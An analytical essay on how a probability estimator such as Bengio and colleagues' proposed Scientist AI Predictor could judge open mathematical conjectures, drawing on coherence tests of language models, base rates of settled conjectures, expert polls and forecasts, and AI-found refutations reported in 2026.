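A heuristic estimator needs someone to write its arguments in a formal language. LawZero wants to avoid this by training a neural network on measurements, mathematics and ordinary text, then asking it how likely any statement is to be true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed this system, the Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In 2026 Bengio and colleagues formally described its core, the Predictor. Their paper sets out requirements and proves some of their consequences, but does not report a working system.

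### Facts and reports

The Predictor learns from a dataset with two kinds of record. A factual record contains a direct measurement, the output of a completed computation, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else is recorded as a "communication act", a report that a named source said something at a certain time and place.

Euler's conjecture about fourth powers would appear in two kinds of record. One would contain the statement that Euler made the claim in 1769, which is true even though the claim is false. The other, a factual record, would contain the computation that confirms Frye's counterexample.

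Whether Euler's claim is true is a separate yes-or-no variable. It is latent, meaning that its value is not in the dataset and the Predictor has to estimate it. Bengio and colleagues require the training procedure to consider "X is true" as a possible explanation whenever a report asserts X, which is meant to stop the Predictor from simply repeating what mathematicians tend to say. As LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* points out, a language model's internal probabilities are about which words come next, not whether a statement is true.

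A report can still be evidence for the claim it contains. Suppose half the claims a researcher considers are true. She publishes 30% of the true ones as conjectures, but only 10% of the false ones, because she usually finds a counterexample first. Then 0.15/(0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, of her published conjectures are true. A Predictor that had learned her habits from the record could assign one of her conjectures a probability of 0.75 without understanding any of the mathematics.

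Someone also has to decide which statements count as proven. The formal model assumes that every factual record is true, but published theorems are sometimes wrong, as the first version of the prover-estimator debate theorem was. Bengio and colleagues accept that a few errors will get in, and recommend quality checks and more cautious answers where safety is at stake. A stricter rule would accept theorems as facts only if their proofs were machine-checked, and treat other published theorems as reports. That would leave very few facts about oversight schemes, since the 2023 debate theorem is unusual in having a proof in Lean.

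### A target of 0 or 1

The Predictor is trained to match a Bayesian posterior, obtained by conditioning a prior on the dataset. The prior gives more weight to theories of the world with shorter descriptions. The training objective is minimized only if the Predictor's answer to every query equals the posterior probability.

For most questions, the probability a Bayesian predictor is trained to give lies strictly between 0 and 1. LawZero gives the example of whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, where the answer is 0.05. Many theories of the weather fit the data but disagree about that day. The posterior averages their predictions, and more data would change that average.

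Averaging has no such effect on a provable conjecture, because the theories being averaged all share the same arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues call a statement deducible if its posterior probability is 0 or 1. Their examples include proven theorems, program outputs and other deductive consequences of the data. The target is therefore the logically omniscient reasoner of standard probability theory. The researcher's habits, which justified an answer of 0.75 above, don't affect the target, because the axioms already settle the conjecture.

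If a conjecture is provable, an answer of 0.75 is off by 0.25, and the training objective penalises that error. The Predictor gives such an answer only because it has not done enough computation. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues named this kind of uncertainty "computational uncertainty", because it shrinks with more computation, such as further training on synthetic examples, rather than with more data.

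The formal model does not build in logical constraints, so a prior could give some weight to impossible worlds in which a provable statement is false. The target for that statement might then be 0.75 rather than 1. But the number would depend on how the prior weighted the impossible worlds, and the 2026 paper gives no rule for setting those weights.

A network can give sensible answers even when it lacks the computation to settle each claim. Suppose it can't tell 100 claims apart, so it has to give them all the same answer, and 30 of them are true. If training penalises the squared difference between its answer and the truth, the average penalty is smallest at 0.3. The network would then be calibrated in the same way as Carol, the forecaster who answered 0.3 to everything. A larger network might learn to separate the claims into groups and answer with the fraction that are true in each group.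 This is probably the best reason to expect useful intermediate answers from the Predictor, but it requires training on claims with known answers that resemble the ones people will later ask about.

The 2025 proposal suggests that such answers could also come from approximate theories. Bengio and colleagues point out that scientists use chemistry to predict how large molecules behave because calculating from quantum physics would take too long. They expect a Predictor with limited computation to favor approximate theories that are quick to compute for the same reason. In number theory, the model that treats primes as randomly scattered could be one such theory.

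Bengio and colleagues leave quantifying computational uncertainty to future work, but they suggest that the entropy of an answer measures it. Entropy is 1 bit for an answer of 0.5 and about 0.08 bits for an answer of 0.99. If a Predictor gives 0.99 to a false conjecture, its answer has low entropy but a very large error, so entropy is a good measure only if the Predictor is already well calibrated.

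They also propose attaching an error margin to each answer. Suppose developers somehow knew that the Predictor was within 0.05 of its target on 99% of queries. For a conjecture that the axioms settle, the target is either 0 or 1. If the Predictor gave 0.97, the target would have to be 1, unless the query was among the other 1%. If it gave 0.7, it would be off by 0.3 or 0.7, so the query would have to be among that 1%, where the margin guarantees nothing. The margin therefore gives no support to intermediate answers about such conjectures. Requesting an interval would not help either, because the statement "the posterior probability of this conjecture is between 0.6 and 0.8" is false for every such conjecture, and a fully trained Predictor would give it a low probability.

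### Epistemic caution

The 2026 paper does prove a result about confident mistakes. For a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, the Predictor fails on a query if its answer is above 1 − ρ/2 when the target is below 1 − ρ, or if its answer is below ρ/2 when the target is above ρ. With ρ = 0.1, for example, it fails if it answers 0.96 when the target is 0.85. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of queries on which it fails shrinks to zero as training continues.

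The proof that the Predictor is epistemically cautious takes only a few lines:

- On every failed query, the answer and the target are more than ρ/2 apart.
- By assumption, there is a margin δ that shrinks to zero during training, and the share of queries on which the answer misses its target by more than δ also shrinks to zero.
- Once δ is below ρ/2, every failed query is among those misses, so the share of failures shrinks to zero too.

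The argument depends on the second step, which Bengio and colleagues assume rather than derive. The posterior is the only minimum of their objective, which is a reason to hope that training will reach it but doesn't prove that it will.

The assumption is especially strong for mathematics. Since the target for a provable or refutable conjecture is 0 or 1, convergence means that the Predictor eventually gets nearly all such conjectures right with near certainty. This is possible because queries have a bounded length and a finite vocabulary, so there are finitely many of them and a table of the correct answers exists. But the assumption doesn't limit how much computation is needed, and developers will use a Predictor that is still far from the limit of convergence.

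In 2025 Bengio and colleagues explained how training can fall short. They compare theories to a landscape where height is probability, and the network to a visually impaired explorer whose altimeter measures only the height of the spot where they are standing. The explorer may never find some of the mountains, which are the highly probable theories. Giving the system every theory scientists have already proposed would help, but it would not have revealed the counterexample to Euler's conjecture before 1988.

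It is also hard to check whether training has succeeded. The 2025 proposal relies on GFlowNets, neural networks that learn to generate candidates in proportion to a score, such as how probable each theory is. According to the UK AI Security Institute's list of open problems, nobody knows an efficient way to measure how closely a GFlowNet fits its target, because the target can't easily be sampled.

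Neither epistemic caution nor calibration implies the other. A Predictor that answers 0.5 to every query never fails, even though it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. If a calibrated Predictor assigns 0.96 to each of 1,000 conjectures, about 40 of them will be false, and with ρ = 0.1 each of those counts as a failure.

Even a cautious Predictor can be confidently wrong about the queries that matter most. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers a distribution of queries, so after any finite amount of training there may be rare queries on which the Predictor is overconfident. They compare this to a well-established scientific theory that fails under conditions nobody had tested. Suppose people ask a million questions, five of them about oversight schemes, and the Predictor is confidently wrong about one in a thousand. Those 1,000 mistakes could include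 its answers to all five oversight questions. Mistakes on those five are more likely than average because conjectures about oversight schemes are unlike most of the training data.

The paper's main safety theorem bounds the probability that training produces a Predictor whose errors combine to cause some specified harm. It explicitly excludes mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, so it does not cover this risk. For high-stakes questions, the paper recommends wide margins and says the system should decline to answer when its uncertainty is large.

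### Averaging over proof sketches

The Predictor can answer a query directly or with the help of an Explainer, which proposes latent statements that bear on the query, such as the steps of an argument. The Predictor estimates how likely those statements are to be true and how likely the answer is given each possibility, and the system averages the results. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch. A good sketch can justify more confidence in a conjecture than the network's direct estimate.

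Suppose the Predictor directly assigns a probability of 0.80 to the conjecture that honest play wins under a new debate protocol. The Explainer then proposes two sketches. One derives the conjecture from a lemma, and the other tries to refute it by adapting a known attack.

| Key statement | Probability that it is true | Conjecture's probability if it is true | Conjecture's probability if it is false | Weighted average |
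|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lemma holds | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| The attack works | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

The average for the lemma is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.69. Weighting the two sketches equally gives 0.565. For longer sketches, the system would sample truth values for the steps from the Predictor's probabilities, get the conjecture's probability given each sample, and average over many samples.

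More computation can now improve the answer one step at a time. If someone finds a proof of the lemma that raises the Predictor's probability for it to 0.98, the first average rises to about 0.94. If the Predictor also checks the derivation of the conjecture and raises the 0.95 to 0.99, the average rises to about 0.98. The system can return the sketch along with the number, so a developer can see which step the remaining doubt comes from.

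A coherent Predictor would have given the same probability all three ways, by the law of total probability. It gave 0.80, 0.69 and 0.44, so at least two of these are wrong, and 0.565 is only the midpoint of the last two. The training objective penalises such disagreements, which should make the Predictor more coherent, though not necessarily more accurate.

One of the conditional probabilities in the table may also be undefined. If the lemma is provable, "the lemma is false" has probability zero under the target posterior, and the probability of the conjecture given that statement is zero divided by zero. The 0.30 in the table then has no correct value for training to approach. If the lemma is refutable, the same is true of the 0.95. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues recognised the general problem, that any answer to an inconsistent question satisfies the training objective, and proposed ensuring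 that questions are consistent. For an open lemma, nobody can do this without first settling it.

The 2025 proposal suggests training the system to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its answer. But a fallacious proof sketch that moves the answer from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces uncertainty just as much as a sound one. The main safeguard is that the Predictor scores every step, so the system rejects bad proofs only as reliably as the Predictor spots bad steps.

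### The bias of proved mathematics

Recorded mathematics is a biased sample of mathematical claims. Textbooks are full of theorems and rarely list plausible claims that turned out to be false. The design strengthens this bias, because every factual record is a true statement, so a refuted claim can appear as a fact only in its negated form. A network that learned from these records how often precise mathematical statements are true would assign open conjectures probabilities that are too high.

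Suppose there are 1,000 claims of some type, of which 500 are true. Mathematicians prove 200 of the true ones and refute 50 of the false ones. Then 80% of the settled claims are true, but only 300 of the 750 open claims are, or 40%. A Predictor that gave each open claim a probability of 0.8 would be badly overconfident. The bias can go the other way in fields where counterexamples are easier to find than proofs.

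The 2026 paper does not discuss this bias. The target posterior is immune to it, since a logically omniscient reasoner does not need to know how often such claims are true. But developers will use a Predictor with limited computation, and its answers to hard questions will depend heavily on such rates.

The formal model includes variables for which statements enter the dataset, so the Predictor could learn that a theorem is in the record because somebody proved it. If half of all claims are true, and mathematicians prove 40% of the true ones and refute 10% of the false ones, the Predictor could use these rates to calculate that an open claim is true with probability 0.5 × 0.6/(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4. But the record contains only 200 proofs, 50 refutations and 750 open claims, not the rates. The counts would be the same if 250 of the 1,000 claims were true, which would make 7% of the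 open ones true, or if 900 were true, which would make 93% of them true. The Predictor needs other evidence to choose between these possibilities.

Computations could provide training questions with known answers. Researchers could pick a set of questions by a fixed rule, record the Predictor's answers, run the computations and add every result to the data for the next training run. This fits the design, which already counts the outputs of programs as facts. For example, the questions could be about random reversible circuits with 24 input bits, like those in the computational no-coincidence conjecture with n = 8. Each circuit has 65,536 inputs that end in eight zeros, and on average about 256 of them should produce an output that also ends in eight zeros. A computer can quickly count how many do. The Predictor could be asked whether the count is above 256, which should be true about half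 the time, and no question would go unanswered because it was too hard. But, as with any training on finite questions, good answers may not carry over to the open conjectures.

Researchers could also add the negation of every theorem to the training data, labelled as false. Half the statements would then be false, so the network could no longer do well by agreeing with everything. But it might learn only to recognise negated theorems. Few people would conjecture that there are finitely many primes, so learning to reject that statement is poor practice for judging real conjectures. False statements that somebody once believed would be more useful, and the dated reports in the dataset contain some, including Euler's.

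### A test of coherence on current models

No published test seems to have measured how well a trained Scientist AI judges conjectures. Bengio and colleagues leave empirical validation of epistemic caution to future work, and the UK AI Security Institute lists benchmarks for such a system's honesty among its open problems.

The closest evidence is about current language models, which have had no Scientist AI training. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether seven models obey the law of total probability, the rule that the debate example broke. Each question came with a short set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine. In separate conversations, a model gave the probability of an outcome, the probability of each hidden cause, and the probability of the outcome given each cause. Potash then compared the model's direct answer for the outcome with the probability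 implied by its other answers. None of the questions was about open mathematics, and the comparison between models used only 95 questions, so this is at best indirect evidence about proof sketches.

Potash measured the gaps in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, the gap between 0.80 and 0.69 in the debate example is about 0.59. The average gap was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, less than two percentage points for each. The worst of the seven models, Claude Haiku 5.5, averaged 0.37. When a question supplied all the numbers and needed only a calculation, every model was nearly coherent. The gaps were largest for claims made up of several linked sub-claims, with evidence described only in words. Haiku averaged 0.80 on these. An argument for an open conjecture is probably more like these claims than like the calculations.

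Within every model, larger gaps were associated with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. A developer can measure the gap without knowing the right answer, and so could use it to flag some unreliable answers about open conjectures, though small gaps would not show that the others were right. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens (units of text) per answer, while three of the less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

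Averaging over hidden causes did not reliably improve the answers. When Gemini 3.8 Flash's two answers differed by more than 0.5, the one calculated from hidden causes was closer to the truth 64% of the time. In such cases, the calculated answer had a larger average error than the other answer for both Haiku (1.41 against 0.89) and DeepSeek V4-Pro (1.09 against 0.75). Potash traced DeepSeek's errors mainly to its probabilities for the hidden causes themselves. In the debate example, these probabilities correspond to the 0.6 for the lemma and the 0.4 for the attack.

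## How often conjectures and mathematicians' forecasts proved right

A predictor that can't settle a conjecture has to rely partly on how often similar conjectures have turned out true. Little data exists on this, even for ordinary mathematics. Mathematicians' forecasts could help if they had a good record, but hardly any of their written forecasts have reached their deadlines.

### Datasets of conjectures

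Most of the data is about how long conjectures stay open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took about 160 conjectures from a Wikipedia list and dropped 16 whose dates they couldn't establish. Of the remaining 144, mathematicians had settled 60 by January 2012. Hisano and Sornette counted refutations together with proofs, so their results don't show how many of the 60 were true.

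Wikipedia's list puts proved and disproved conjectures under separate headings, so they are easy to count, but the count would be a poor base rate for new conjectures. A conjecture has to become famous to get on the list, and the list includes a warning that people did not necessarily believe the disproved ones. Other lists are even less suitable. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) includes a table of conjectures since 1960 with a column for who proved each one but none for who refuted it, so a forecaster who learned from that table would conclude that conjectures are always true.

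Hisano and Sornette found that a constant 1% chance per year of a conjecture being settled, which means an average wait of 100 years, fits the data about as well as more complicated models. They tried three other distributions but had too few conjectures to tell them apart. They also think the list is missing many conjectures that were settled within a few years or decades, since those rarely become famous.

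*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Bergal for the research group AI Impacts, analysed conjectures that the group had found on Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020. Her survival curve fits a half-life of 117 years, compared with 69 years at Hisano and Sornette's constant rate of 1% per year. A given conjecture's chance of being settled within ten years is about 6% on her estimate and 10% on theirs, although both started from Wikipedia. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. Her results also don't separate true conjectures from false ones.

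P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly find the answer to every problem whose answers it can quickly check. In 2010 Arbesman and Courtland estimated in *New Scientist* that it had a 50% chance of being settled by 2024, but it is still open in 2026. They based their estimate on how long 18 solved problems had taken, which makes waiting times look too short because it leaves out problems that remain open. Hisano and Sornette included open problems and got 41%.

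The 41% was probably too high even on their own model. They mention an allowance for the growing number of mathematicians, but 41% is also the chance of settling a problem from 1971 within 53 years at a constant 1% per year. By 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 of those years, so at the same rate the chance of a solution in the remaining 12 was about 11%.

A constant rate also implies that a conjecture's age doesn't affect its chance of being resolved in the next year. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, compare this with a rule of thumb that treats the present as a random moment in a problem's lifetime. Under that rule, a problem that has been open for t years has a 75% chance of staying open for at least t/3 more. For a conjecture 87 years old, the constant rate gives the same probability. For one 200 years old, the rule gives a 75% chance of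 staying open for at least another 67 years, while the constant rate gives 51%.

The past may be a poor guide to the next decade. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced ten mathematical advances, all announced on one day in August, including solutions to three of Paul Erdős's problems. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, told the magazine that such models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

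### Polls, bets and markets

The best record of what experts believe about an open problem is a series of three polls on P versus NP by the computer scientist William Gasarch. In the first (Gasarch 2002), 61% of the 100 respondents thought that P and NP differ. That share rose to 83% of 152 respondents in the second (*SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, 2012) and 88% of 124 in the third (Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, 2019).

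The apparent growth in confidence that P and NP differ mostly reflects fewer people declining to answer. In 2002, 22% said they didn't know. The 2019 poll used an online form with boxes for yes and no, and everybody chose one. Among those who answered yes or no, the share who thought P and NP differ was 87% in 2002, 91% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

A share of votes is also not a probability, because someone who is 51% sure that P and NP differ votes the same way as someone who is 99.9% sure. If 88% of people vote that P and NP differ, the group's average credence could be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.94. Gasarch reported that 99% of people known to have thought seriously about the problem voted that P and NP differ, against 87% of everyone else.

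Of the 15 people who voted in the 2019 poll that P equals NP, two contradicted themselves by also voting that the polynomial hierarchy, a tower of complexity classes built on top of NP, does not collapse. If P equals NP, the hierarchy collapses to its lowest level. Gasarch thinks the two voters were confused.

None of the questions about truth in these polls has been resolved, but some of the predicted dates have passed. In 2002, 17 people expected somebody to settle P versus NP before 2020, and all of them were wrong. By 2012, only two respondents still expected an answer by 2019. Clyde Kruskal answered 2036 in both the first and third polls.

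Researchers have also made a few bets on proofs. In 1975 Michael Sipser bet Leonard Adleman an ounce of gold that somebody would prove P and NP different by the end of the century, and he paid up in 2000. His loss is only weak evidence about whether they differ. Scott Aaronson believed that they do, but in 2010 he promised $200,000 of his own money if a newly announced proof of this won the official million-dollar prize. Other researchers soon found serious flaws in the proof, so he kept his money.

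In the late 1980s, Noga Alon and Peter Sarnak made a bet about how common Ramanujan graphs are. These are networks that are as well connected as possible for their number of links. Sarnak thought that almost no regular graphs (those in which every point has the same number of links) are Ramanujan, and Alon thought that almost all are. According to Quanta Magazine's *New Proof Settles Decades-Old Bet About Connected Networks* (2025), three mathematicians proved in December 2024 that the share is about 69%. Both men were wrong, though Alon says he was "a little bit more correct". They had never agreed on exact terms, and Sarnak does not remember making the bet. Even if each man had stated a probability for his own side, the two probabilities might have added up to 1, leaving none for an intermediate share.

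Actual probabilities are rarer. In 2018 the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a table of estimated likelihoods for open problems in his field. He gave 80% to the claim that P and NP differ and 50% to the claim that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of shallow circuits, differ. In Lance Fortnow's *NP is Hard* (2018), another complexity theorist with much the same evidence calls the remaining 20% for P = NP "nearly 20% too high". In a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, Williams calls his numbers "nothing too rigorous" and says that the comparison between problems matters more, so he was aiming for discrimination rather than calibration. Both problems are still open, so these two estimates can't yet be checked.

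Forecasting websites mostly ask about dates. Tamay (2019) asked on the website Metaculus, in *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?*, and the median answer from 77 forecasters was May 2043. The question closed in July 2021, so that median implied about three times the settlement rate that Hisano and Sornette had estimated. Two other users, clearthis and Caracoa, asked in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* whether an AI would solve one of these problems before July 2025. There are seven Millennium Prize Problems, all famous, and each has a $1 million prize. The forecasters gave a solution by that date a 1% chance, and it did not happen.

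The clearest question about truth is Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, which asks whether the hypothesis will be proved or disproved if it is settled by 2100. In December 2024, 63 forecasters put the chance that it will be proved true at 92%. That figure is conditional on the hypothesis being settled, so it can differ from the forecasters' credence in the hypothesis itself. If a false Riemann hypothesis were twice as likely to be settled by 2100 as a true one, because a single counterexample would be enough, 92% would correspond to a credence of about 96%. The forecasters may have to wait 74 more years to find out whether they were right, so they have little reason to be careful.

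Only three of these numerical forecasts have come due: the 50% and 41% forecasts that P versus NP would be solved by 2024, and the 1% forecast of an AI solution by July 2025. They cover just two events, both about when a solution would arrive, so they can't be used to compute a calibration curve for mathematicians' credences in the truth of conjectures.

### Older reversals

Without scored forecasts, people who write about mathematical intuition tend to cite conjectures that turned out false, and two favourites are about whole numbers. In 1897 Franz Mertens conjectured that a running total over the whole numbers from 1 to n is between −√n and √n for every n above 1. The total leaves out numbers divisible by a square larger than 1. It rises by 1 for each remaining number with an even number of prime factors and falls by 1 for each with an odd number. In 1919 George Pólya, who later wrote about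 plausible reasoning, conjectured that for every n above 1, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats.

Pólya's conjecture and Mertens's conjecture are both false. Pólya's first fails at n = 906,150,257. By 1985, people had checked Mertens's for every n up to several billion. That year Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it without finding a number for which it fails, and nobody has found one since.

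But a specialist who trusted the theoretical arguments over the computer checks would have correctly predicted that both conjectures were false, so these were not really failures of expert judgement. If the additions and subtractions were like coin flips, the total in Mertens's conjecture would be outside its limits about 20% of the time, and Pólya's conjecture would fail quite early. This model was wrong about the details, since the totals stay much smaller than it predicts for as far as anyone has computed them. But in 1942 Albert Ingham showed that either conjecture would imply special relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that nobody had any reason to expect.

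The refutation of the bunkbed conjecture, which dates from the 1980s, was more of a surprise. The conjecture concerns a network and an identical copy placed above it, with vertical posts joining some of the points to their copies. It was that, after links within the two levels are deleted at random, a point is at least as likely to stay connected to another point on its own level as to that point's copy on the other level. According to Quanta Magazine's *Math's 'Bunkbed Conjecture' Has Been Debunked* (2024), this seemed obvious. Three mathematicians found a counterexample with 7,222 points in each copy, for which the two probabilities differ by far less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, too little for any simulation to detect.

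Complexity theory is closer to oversight schemes, and it has three well-known reversals of its own. One concerns a machine searching a maze of one-way passages, with memory for little more than a few room numbers. If the machine may guess, it can easily confirm that the exit is reachable by guessing a route one step at a time. Most researchers expected that it could not confirm that the exit is unreachable. In 1987 Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi independently showed that it can, by counting. Once the machine has counted the rooms reachable within k steps, it can guess a route to each of them and use the count to check that it has found them all. From these rooms it can work out how many are reachable within k + 1 steps, and so on until it has counted every reachable room. It can then check that the exit is not among them. In terms of complexity classes, this result is NL = coNL.

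The next surprise was IP = PSPACE, Shamir's 1990 theorem on what a single prover can convince a weak judge to accept. Two years earlier, Fortnow and Sipser had published evidence against even a much weaker version. They constructed a black box for which some problems in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check, have no interactive proofs. Fortnow then helped find the method that made Shamir's theorem possible.

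In 2018 Fortnow argued that stories of surprising theorems should not make anyone doubt that P and NP differ. He wrote that people who tell these stories ignore the vast majority of theorems, which went the way everyone expected, and he compared them to someone who buys a lottery ticket because other people have won. He added that complexity theory had seen no surprise of that size since the early 1990s.

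Less than two years later, Zhengfeng Ji and four co-authors announced a proof that MIP* = RE. It implies that a judge with limited computing power can verify that a computer program eventually stops by questioning two provers who share quantum entanglement but can't communicate. No algorithm can decide whether every program stops. The theorem also refuted Alain Connes's 1976 conjecture about infinite-dimensional algebras. Opinion on the conjecture had been divided, but few people had expected the two provers to be so powerful.

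Fortnow's objection to cherry-picking still holds, because one more surprise in thirty years is not many. But in all three results a weak machine or judge could do more than experts expected, which matters for oversight. If that is typical, experts may be too pessimistic about claims that some protocol exists, but three famous cases are not enough to show that it is.

### The refutations of 2026

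AI systems have recently produced more reversals. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a benchmark of less famous conjectures, mentions two that made the news. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős proposed in 1946. It says that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane grows only barely faster than n, and so more slowly than n^(1+ε) for every ε above zero. After the announcement, Will Sawin showed that this number can exceed n^1.014 for infinitely many n.

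Most specialists seem to have believed the conjecture, and Erdős had offered $500 for settling it. There is no well-known probability for it from before the announcement. Analogous results for other definitions of distance gave evidence both for and against it. Jiří Matoušek showed in 2011 that under most definitions the count grows only slightly faster than n, but Pavel Valtr had already found a definition for which it grows as fast as n^(4/3).

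Testing small sets of points could not have settled the question. A unit-spaced square grid of a million points has about 2 million pairs at unit distance, while Sawin's bound guarantees only about 1.2 million. His bound exceeds the grid's count only beyond about 3 × 10²¹ points.

Experts checked the disproof unusually fast. Nine mathematicians, including Alon, Timothy Gowers and Sawin, signed a companion paper. Gowers said that if a human had written the paper and sent it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, he would have recommended it without hesitation.

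The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is that a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials whenever its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and subtracting y² from the first coordinate reverses it. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions and said that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was used to discover it.

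This was less surprising than the unit distance result because experts had been unsure. Arno van den Essen, who wrote a standard book on the conjecture, titled a 1997 paper *To believe or not to believe*. The conjecture was also notorious for wrong proofs, some of which fooled experts for years. Again, there is no well-known earlier probability to score.

A counterexample of this kind hardly needs a referee, because anyone with a computer algebra program can check it. They can compute the determinant to see whether it is constant, then put in two different points to see whether the map sends them to the same place, in which case it has no inverse. Someone would very probably have found a mistake in such a public claim within days, and Adamczewski was still listing the result after the end of July. The counterexample also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, since extra coordinates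 can be left unchanged, but the two-dimensional case remains open. If a forecaster had given the Jacobian conjecture a probability without specifying the dimension, people could now dispute whether to score it.

The most famous case came in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. The prize was available for a proof either way, so mathematicians could work on the problem without committing to a side. Terence Tao had shown in 2016 that a modified version of the equations breaks down, and according to the description of the prediction market *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved*, he thought the real ones might as well. Martin Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing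 (so far)* (2026) that everyone had agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. But he said so afterwards, and he was talking about when the problem would be solved, not whether the equations would turn out to break down.

On the day OpenAI announced its claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), presented the problem as solved. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that nobody had independently verified the proof and that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, had not accepted it. Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed by NPR believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but found it very hard to learn anything from. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, which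 leaves much less room for errors in the reasoning, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the prize problem. A formal statement that differs from its author's intended meaning is called a misformalisation.

The result tests how well forecasters understand AI, but not their beliefs about fluids. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) gave a median of December 2035 for an AI solution to a Millennium problem and about a one in four chance of one before 2030. The Navier–Stokes proof was announced three months later. The question is still open because it requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, but the median now looks far too late. Another market, *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, stood at 71% in July 2025. It counts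 the Millennium problems as important, so the proof should settle it if it holds up.

### Why settled conjectures are a biased sample

All three results are counterexamples: a set of points, a map, and a flow that blows up. Counterexamples are often found sooner than proofs, so these results don't show that conjectures are usually false. Companies also announce their successes, and Adamczewski complains that such reports don't disclose which other problems the AI systems attempted, so nobody knows the success rate.

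In his 2019 poll, Gasarch asked people who believe that P and NP differ to imagine hearing from three eminent theorists that somebody had settled the problem, without hearing which way, and then to guess the answer. Of 89 respondents, 72 still guessed that P and NP differ, and 17 switched to guessing that they are equal. Gasarch would have switched, because somebody could find a clever algorithm tomorrow that proves P equals NP, while a proof that they differ seems far away.

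Suppose someone learns that P versus NP has been settled, but not which way. How much this should change their credence depends on how confident they were and how much faster one kind of answer arrives. Williams put 80% on P and NP being different. If a proof that they are equal, given that they are, is four times as likely to turn up by tomorrow as a proof that they differ, given that they do, then hearing tomorrow that the problem has been settled should lower his credence to 50%, since 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 4) = 0.5. Someone who was 99% sure would still be 96% sure.

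Amateurs seem to find it easier to "prove" that P equals NP than that it doesn't. Among the 116 claimed solutions on Gerhard Woeginger's list, Ken Regan (2020) counted 62 that the classes are equal and 49 that they are different. He suggests that it is easier to imagine having found one algorithm that works than having ruled out infinitely many.

The same effect can distort a whole record of settled conjectures. Suppose mathematicians pose 1,000 conjectures, and 800 of them are true. Each year, of the conjectures still open, they prove about 0.54% of the true ones and refute about 1.7% of the false ones.

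| Years since the conjectures were posed | Proved | Refuted | Share of settled conjectures that are true | Share of open conjectures that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 31 | 57% | 82% |
| 30 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 85% |
| 100 | 335 | 164 | 67% | 93% |
| 300 | 642 | 199 | 76% | 99% |

After 30 years, 60% of the settled conjectures are true, compared with 85% of those still open and 80% of the whole group. The share of settled conjectures that are true approaches 80% only as mathematicians settle nearly all of them, which takes centuries. The remaining open conjectures become more likely to be true as mathematicians disprove most of the false ones, so in a field like this a conjecture's age is evidence in its favour.

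Scoring only the settled conjectures can also rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose one forecaster gave each of the 1,000 conjectures a probability of 0.8 and another gave each 0.6. After 30 years, the first has a Brier score of 0.28 on the settled conjectures, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5, and the second has 0.24. Over all 1,000 conjectures, the first would score better, with 0.16 against 0.20.

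Anyone who knew the two rates could correct for this. Mathematicians have settled 15% of the true conjectures, so 120 proofs imply 120/0.15 = 800 true conjectures. They have settled 40% of the false ones, so 80 refutations imply 80/0.4 = 200 false conjectures. The true share is therefore 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. In principle, the dates of proofs and refutations could help to estimate the rates, but Hisano and Sornette couldn't determine the shape of even one curve from 60 settled conjectures, and this correction would need two curves. AI systems may also be changing both rates, possibly by different factors.

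The bias should go the other way for claims that some oversight protocol exists, because such claims are easier to prove than to refute. If the two rates in the example are swapped, mathematicians will have proved 320 of the claims and refuted 30 after 30 years. A forecaster who looked only at the settled claims would think that 91% of such claims are true, but among those still open the share is 74%.

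## The record of unproven assumptions in cryptography

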